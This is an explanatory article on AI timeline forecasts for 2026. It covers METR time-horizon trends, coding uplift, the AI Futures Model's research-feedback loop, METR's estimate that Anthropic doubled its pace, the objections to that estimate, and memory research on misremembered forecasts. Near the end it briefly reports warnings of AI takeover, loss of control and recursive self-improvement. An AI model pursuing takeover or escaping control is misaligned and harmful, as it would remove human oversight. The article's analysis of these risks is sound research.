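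*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this easy stretch and the best models had left it by early 2025, so the trend for those years probably exaggerates their progress. The easy stretch can't explain the growth after that. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from one hour to about forty in roughly 19 months, also doubling every 3.6 months.

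### Growth that speeds up

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. An AI that can manage a one-year project has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes, so later doublings may be easier. If AI eventually beats people at projects of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, which can't happen under steady doubling.

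If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and infinitely many of them take only 40 months in total. The 2,000-hour horizon then arrives in May 2028, a year earlier than with steady doubling, and by August 2029 the horizon has passed every finite length. The choice of required horizon also matters much less. A horizon of a century comes less than eight months after a horizon of one year, compared with almost 27 months under steady doubling.

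The evidence for such a curve is mixed. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Doubling times have shortened since then, but a single switch to a faster steady rate would also shorten them. November's figure of 3.6 months is no shorter than METR's earlier figures for models since 2024. *AI 2027* included an accelerating curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against that curve, and the best result was still below four hours the following spring. METR also considered a curve that eventually levels off, but rejected it because growth showed no sign of slowing. However, the early part of such a curve looks exponential and gives almost no information about where the ceiling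 is.

Kokotajlo's 2034 date for the Automated Coder came from assuming steady growth instead of the accelerating kind.

### Which horizon amounts to automation

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need for a company to do without programmers. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo put it at three years. He then cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and in the same update, the AI Futures Project reported, he shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. If the horizon doubles steadily from three hours, the two changes together bring the date forward by almost two years, but only the change in doubling time rests mainly on measurements. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite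 horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of somebody's job. Its tasks suit a newcomer, come almost entirely from computing and have answers that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite results. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field is 100 times shorter, it needs 6.6 extra doublings to reach the same length, which would take a little over two years at four months per doubling and almost four years at seven.

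In its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

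OpenAI's figures also show a gap between tidy tasks and everyday ones. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that its AI could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how agents perform in its researchers' daily work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks at no more than a few hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

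Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger difference at 80%. Extending METR's measurements gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the gap is growing. A constant gap of that size would delay the forecast date by seven doublings, and a growing gap would delay it further because it means that the doubling time on real work is longer.

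Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. The objection weakens the 80% comparison, because if a quarter of the tasks researchers give to AI have no solution, no system can reach 80% success at any task length. It affects the 50% figures less, and they still differ by a factor of ten or more.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI's ability has equal steps, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. If so, a straight line on METR's graph shows steady growth in the horizon METR measures, but not necessarily in ability. The line has predicted METR's own results a year ahead fairly well. But a date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI or superintelligence also assumes that some horizon on programming tasks amounts to matching experts at law, management or choosing what to research, which the line cannot show.

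### Coding uplift

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a quantity with a clearer finishing point. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the present uplift is U₀ and the excess doubles every d months, it reaches the level U* after

d × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1)) months.

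Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. Other inputs give the following dates.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
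|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 20 | January 2031 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. METR's study, updated in February 2026, found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which includes work that AI probably speeds up less than coding. Lifland and colleagues think that Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their uplift. Employees rarely see how long the same job would have taken without AI.

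The doubling time also relies on those employees' reports. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the error cancels out of the doubling time. But a small error in the first figure has a large effect because that figure was so close to 1. Had it been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time before these adjustments would have been 2.7 months.

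The required uplift affects the forecast date least. The full AI Futures Model gives 32 in its median case, but the forecasters lowered this to 20 because the model ignores coding that AI can do less efficiently than people. Using 32 delays the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's main advantage over extrapolating time horizons, where the plausible required horizon ranges from a year to infinity.

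### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The third quantity is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Lifland and colleagues relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the range of $10 billion, and its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasters expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. A twentyfold rise would take 1.3 years at tenfold annual growth and 1.9 years at fivefold.

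Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but less closely tied to ability, because it also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers and how much profit it makes on each use. A company that kept its best models for its own researchers might automate its programming without any rise in sales. The forecasters also have to guess how much a company will be earning when it no longer needs programmers.

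Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be, because he had guessed the inputs for all three methods. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but acknowledged that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

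By November the group was applying the same approach to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from employees' reports of labour uplift and got mid-2028, but warned that such reports may be too optimistic. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how far it had automated its research tasks gave late 2027. Neither calculation allows for AI speeding up its own development, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged to be happening already.

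## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI is speeding up the research that improves it, extending the past trend gives a date that is too late. The AI Futures Project built its model around this feedback. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and the Project's forecasters moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil still put the median date for full automation at 2040. Much of the disagreement is about whether research can keep accelerating while experiments need scarce computing power, and whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else.

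### The loop inside the AI Futures Model

The model simulates a leading AI company through time. At each moment it goes through the same calculation:

1. It takes the company's computing power and human staff from a forecast of how both will grow. Some of the computing power trains new AI systems, and some runs experiments or AI workers.
2. It multiplies the computing power used for training by software efficiency to get effective compute. If better algorithms let the company train an equally able AI with a tenth of the computing power, software efficiency has risen tenfold.
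3. It works out how much coding the staff and the AI can do between them. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more kinds of coding task.
4. It combines this coding labour with the computing power for experiments to get the rate of experiments. Neither can fully replace the other, so a company with a million AI programmers still has to wait for chips.
5. It multiplies that rate by research taste to get research effort. AI's taste also improves with effective compute.
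6. It adds the effort to a running total. The total determines software efficiency, which goes back into step 2.

In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. After that, extra programmers barely help because the company can't run enough experiments to keep them busy. Further acceleration comes mostly from research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI's taste equals that of the best human researchers, and the later milestones lie beyond that point. Changing a single setting for taste could therefore lengthen the step from coding to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

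Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs, so the modellers give each one a range with probabilities. A computer draws a random value for every input, runs the simulation, and repeats this thousands of times. The median date is when half the runs have reached the milestone. A single run with every input set to its median can give a much earlier date than this, because it contains no unlucky draws. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. If five independent inputs each have a 20% chance of delaying progress for years, 67% of the runs will contain at least one long delay.

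### When each improvement makes the next one faster

Whether the loop runs away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Let S be software efficiency and R the total research done so far, with

S = Rʳ.

The exponent r is the return on research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to S:

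dR/dt = kS,

where k is a constant. To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but an AI workforce twice as large does it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is more than 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is less than 1, they get longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

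| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

With r at 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years. That can't happen, so at some point r must fall or the equations must stop applying. Estimates of r are too uncertain to show which row is right. In a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put its starting value between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.

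The simple case also leaves out experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

With the second quantity fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research output only 1.46-fold. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.8. When r is 1.4, which gave an explosion in the simple case, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last. A company could avoid this slowdown by giving its researchers more chips or by using AI that is much better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model includes both effects, and its dates for the later milestones depend heavily on the assumed size of each.

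### A critique of the earlier model

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long attack on the Project's first timelines model, which had come out with *AI 2027*. titotal objected to the model's accelerating curve for time horizons, which reaches infinity after the same number of months whether the horizon starts at an hour or a second. The forecast therefore hardly depended on how capable AI already was. titotal also found that the model's assumed speed-up from AI did not fit the past when projected backwards, and that the code differed in places from the published description. Other curves fitted the same few measurements equally well.

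Lifland accepted several of these points and corrected the errors. He still expected growth in horizons to speed up, and argued that people who have to plan for advanced AI need a best guess even if the modelling behind it is rough. titotal thought readers had mistaken this model for rigorous research, but did not object to rough models in general.

The critique was right that the data could not support such a specific curve, but it did not show that the dates were too early. The evidence that later changed the forecasts most was not about time horizons.

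### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true factor was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The assessors, whose combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

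The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers models the company has not released. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

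METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought something other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster.

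Two versions of an Anthropic document suggest how much redaction can hide. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a figure in the private version. In that version, the company also said that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

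This does not mean that Anthropic's AI was improving itself without people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". In a separate September evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. AI may still lack research taste. Developers train AI to code by rewarding correct answers, and Newsroom America explains that this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

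Greenblatt had expected much less acceleration, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was not surprised by the factor of two and thought that those who were surprised had ignored what the companies had been telling them for months.

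### From a factor of two to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated that the part of the acceleration that came from AI was a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a similar number, 1.72, and raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives 1.74. Raising METR's range of 1.3 to 3 to the same power gives roughly 1.2 to 2.4, so the evidence is consistent with anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

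Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The forecasters therefore kept the model and its ranges of inputs but discarded the simulated runs that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most runs that fit only the November figure.

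Filtering runs this way is a reasonable use of new evidence, but it is risky when the evidence is so surprising. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would reach 1.7 by November, and many of those would need several extreme inputs at once. The surprise might also mean that the model's structure is wrong, in which case the surviving runs could be wrong as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also relied on simpler methods.

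| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the inputs are treated as uncertain |
| Trend in how much research speeds up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year earlier |
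| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027, if the software loop runs away |

Most of these dates are based on METR's estimate, and the separate extrapolations of uplift and automation are based on figures from Anthropic. So if Anthropic's recent progress was unusual for some reason other than AI, all of these dates are probably too early.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress also implies a far larger increase in how fast researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through the case where the overall rate of progress doubles. Progress comes from both training compute and software, and growth in training compute has not sped up. For the total rate to double, software must now improve three times as fast if it used to supply half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Because some of the acceleration may not come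 from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Software research in turn needs labour and experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine, the square of the improvement in software. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the present figure may be about ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 12. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

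### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Data from a second company showed an acceleration too. In November OpenAI published the loss, or average prediction error, of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The yearly fall in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, went from about 2% to about 14%. The usual scaling formula predicts a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in size or data removes less error than the last.

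This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and explained that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Much of AI's skill at coding and science comes from that stage. Broad indexes of ability showed no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss depends on one prediction at a time, whereas on most tests a model can reason at length before it answers.

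The fall may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, which fits the timing well, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas from human researchers, and then used computing power that had built up. If gw is right, the steep line should flatten during 2027, because a backlog can only be used once.

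### Objections to the 2027 forecast

Anthropic's acceleration may have a similar explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed the first case to AI doing research, since the AI of 2024 was not good enough. Anthropic may have gained from the same training method a year later. This would explain when its scores began to rise faster without AI speeding up AI research, though METR's redacted evidence might rule it out.

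dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph as a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one. That fits the points quite well too. It leaves a smaller acceleration than METR's, but still a substantial one.

Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, but later had doubts, including one about experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power Anthropic used for research. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of that computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips, so Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic did. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*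 (Tadepalli, 2026), a follow-up on 28 November, uses the same argument to put AI's share of the speed-up below half.

AI would still be an indirect cause if it was the reason Anthropic bought the chips. But the distinction matters for a forecast because a company can copy software at almost no cost, whereas it can move chips from other work to experiments only until the other work runs short of chips. After that, it has to wait for factories to make more.

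Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Cotra's calculation requires. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, research output would rise by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9, under Greenblatt's formula. Cutting the computing power for research to 9% of its present level would divide output by about the same amount, so Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of that computing power, or 98% of its researchers, before giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Those answers imply that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

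The comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI asked what its researchers would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, not instead of no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than 1.3. OpenAI's question is still probably the better one, because people have to think about all their work to say what they would give up, while people asked for a multiple may remember the one job that went unusually fast.

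Tadepalli counts Google DeepMind's recent progress as evidence against a large effect from internal AI. The company had seemed to have weaker internal models than its competitors, so it should have been falling behind if internal AI now decided who led the field. Instead, its public models caught up during the autumn. Tadepalli allows that the gap between unreleased models may remain.

These objections concern how fast AI research is going. Tadepalli points out that METR measured nothing about the step from superhuman AI research to general expertise, so the doubt about that step would remain even if METR's figures were exactly right. The AI Futures Model treats Top-Expert-Dominating AI as a further milestone of AI research, so if the doubt is justified, the model's dates for everything after the Superhuman AI Researcher are too early.

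Ramez Naam argued against runaway self-improvement in September 2026, before METR's report came out. He has long held that the difficulty of designing a mind may rise faster than the ability of the designer. His 2014 essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* considers the case where difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence required. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as capable as that team, and so less capable than itself. This resembles the simple loop with r at 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The argument is sound if difficulty does grow as the square, but nobody has measured this, and an AI can also improve by running more copies or using more chips. Naam's later estimate that AI can reliably do only 12-minute jobs in OpenAI's everyday work is a more direct challenge, because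 if it is right, scores on well-specified tasks are a poor guide to how much research AI can take over.

Erdil has argued for several years that AI progress depends on computing power and real-world data as much as on researchers' ideas, and that automating the researchers therefore removes only one of the limits. His median is 2040, but in a debate on 27 November he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, so he does not rule out the Project's forecast.

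### Shorter dates, and what they refer to

METR's report moved other people towards earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, came to expect it by 2030. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a major reason, and Patel thought AI might succeed as suddenly at AI research.

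| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
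| Tadepalli | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Unlikely in 2027; no later date given |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Christiano's warning is about a danger he considers possible, not his median date for it, so it is compatible with the view of Mowshowitz, who also regards loss of control in 2027 as realistic but unlikely. Patel's and Erdil's dates are ten years apart, but they are for different events, since full automation may require robots and factories that an AI equal to every expert would still have to build. The clearest disagreement is over the Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had deliberately slowed down.

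## Why a remembered year is weak evidence

Anyone who followed AI forecasts through 2026 saw dozens of dates for half a dozen milestones and probably remembers only a few of the years. Someone who remembers 2034 may be remembering another person's forecast ("I read that it would be 2034") or their own ("I always said 2034"). Readers lose track of where a number came from and what it referred to, while forecasters tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. Psychologists have tested both kinds of memory, but not with AI forecasts, so applying their results to AI dates is an inference.

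### What readers forget

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for keeping track of where a memory came from. In *Who Said What?* (Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues, 2024), 102 students and university staff watched an 11-minute film in which five women separately described the same nightclub assault. Each woman gave four details that the others left vague, such as the name of the club. After five minutes of number puzzles, the participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions about these details and chose which woman had supplied each one. Those who had only watched the film got 83% of the details right but 43% of the sources. Those who had also been writing down follow-up questions got 77% of the details and 40% of the sources right.

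Guessing alone would have scored 25% on the details and 20% on the sources. If people guessed whenever they did not know, those who only watched knew about 78% of the details and 29% of the sources. Suppose someone has read five articles about AI dates, remembers sources as well as those people did, and is no more likely to pick one wrong article than another. The article they name is about three times as likely to be the right one as any other single article, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

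Feeling sure of a source does little to show that the memory is right. Participants labelled each answer as something they remembered, something they just knew, or a guess. They admitted to guessing for about two thirds of their wrong answers about details, but for fewer than half of their wrong answers about sources. The five women were easy to confuse because they were similar in age and told much the same story, but newspapers covering the same forecast are also alike. Participants took the test minutes after the film, while a reader trying to place an article from last winter has had far longer to forget.

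People who have forgotten a claim's source often guess it from how believable the claim seems. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants read statements, some labeled with their source. For statements they still remembered a short time later, the estimated chance of remembering the source ranged from zero to 24%. When participants guessed, they tended to attribute the less credible statements to advertisements. By the same logic, a reader who has forgotten where the 2034 date came from may credit it to a research institute or a tabloid, depending on how plausible it seems.

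People can also remember a claim as better supported than it was. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* compared statements that a speaker had only asserted with others that the speaker claimed to have seen to be true. Participants more often misremembered a bare assertion as something the speaker had claimed to see than the other way round, and the more believable they had found a statement, the more likely they were to recall it as "seen". In the same way, a reader might remember a columnist's unsupported remark about 2034 as a research finding.

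Exact numbers are easy to misremember because people tend to keep the gist of what they read and then fit the figures to it. Ohio State University's *You create your own false information, study finds* (2019) describes an experiment in which Jason Coronel and two colleagues gave 110 people short texts with statistics on four public issues, then unexpectedly asked them to write the numbers down. One text reported that the number of Mexican immigrants in the United States fell from 12.8 million in 2007 to 11.7 million in 2014. Most people believe that it rose, and some participants recalled both figures exactly but swapped them. Eye-tracking had shown people looking back and forth between figures that contradicted their expectations, so they had noticed the figures.

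In a second experiment, each person saw only the numbers that the previous person had written from memory. On average, the first person remembered a fall of 1.1 million as a rise of 900,000, and by the end of the chain the rise had grown to 4.6 million. Coronel acknowledged that explaining the surprising figures might have helped people remember them, and that features of real conversations might stop an error from spreading. Still, a reader who knows that AI forecasts have mostly been moving earlier could easily remember a revision from 2031 to 2035 as one from 2035 to 2031.

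People also misremember when they learned something. Older events often seem more recent than they are, which survey researchers call telescoping. This can change the forecast if the article gave a number of years instead of a date. Someone who read in 2024 that AGI was ten years away, but now thinks the article appeared in 2026, will turn a forecast of 2034 into one of 2036. Even an error of a few months matters when opinions change as quickly as they did in 2026.

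### How forecasters remember their own forecasts

A further problem is that forecasters have usually seen some of what happened next. Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember one's earlier estimate as closer to what happened than it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested for it using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each visit, students at two Israeli universities gave the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities or, if they could not, to give the ones they would have chosen at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

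116 students completed both rounds. Hindsight bias would lead students to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower probabilities to the rest. The researchers counted how many students erred mostly in this direction. Without any bias, about 50% should.

| Events that the students believed | Recalled after two weeks | Recalled after three to six months |
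|---|---|---|
| had happened | 67% | 84% |
| had not happened | 64% | 51% |

The bias was clear for events that had happened and weak or absent for those that had not. It seemed to grow with time, although the difference between 67% and 84% was not quite statistically significant.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. When students believed an event had happened, they remembered an original forecast of p% as about (54 + 0.37p)%, so 30% became about 65%. When they believed it had not happened, they remembered the forecast as about (7 + 0.63p)%, so 30% became about 26%.

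According to Fischhoff and Beyth, people recalling an old forecast probably start from how likely the event seems now and adjust too little. This also makes the past look less surprising, and forecasters who do not remember being surprised have little reason to change their methods. The students believed that a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had.

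Making an explicit forecast did not reduce the bias in the students' memories. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, estimated after the visits what they would have said beforehand. Their estimates showed about the same bias when measured against the typical forecasts of the students who had made predictions. A written forecast can therefore correct a forecaster's memory only if the forecaster rereads it.

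Later research has found the bias beyond students and diplomacy. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on it, covering people of all ages around the world and subjects such as medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. Blank et al. describe a 1977 study by Fischhoff that found the same distortion in memory for facts. After people learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, not China, they remembered being more confident of that answer than they had been.

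Experts also misremember their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for almost twenty years, usually by asking them to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, so he had their original answers. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that Tetlock found the experts routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given once they knew the outcome. Collins adds in *Expert Political Judgment* that the effect was smaller among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has used the Nixon experiment to warn intelligence analysts about judging their past estimates from memory.

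Unlike Nixon's visits, most AI milestones have not been reached, so nobody can have hindsight about them. But forecasters have seen many events along the way. A researcher who predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in the 2050s, as the typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey did, might now remember giving a much earlier year. The same person might also remember giving an earlier date for AGI, because AGI now seems closer too, but none of these experiments tested whether the bias spreads to events still in the future.

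### Gaps in two forecasters' records

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept better records than most people, but the history of their medians that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 has many gaps. Lifland knows that his median in January 2024 was 2038 because he gave it in a workshop survey. He writes, "I forget exactly why I updated toward shorter timelines", but suggests that GPT-4 and Cotra's revised forecast probably contributed. He has also forgotten why he moved to 2035 later that year, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. If so, his 2035 date was not fully independent of theirs.

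He had a similar lapse when AXRP interviewed him in August 2026. He gave a 10 or 20% chance for the goals of the AIs in *AI 2027* while admitting "I forget what we said", but readers could easily repeat the figure as the team's published estimate.

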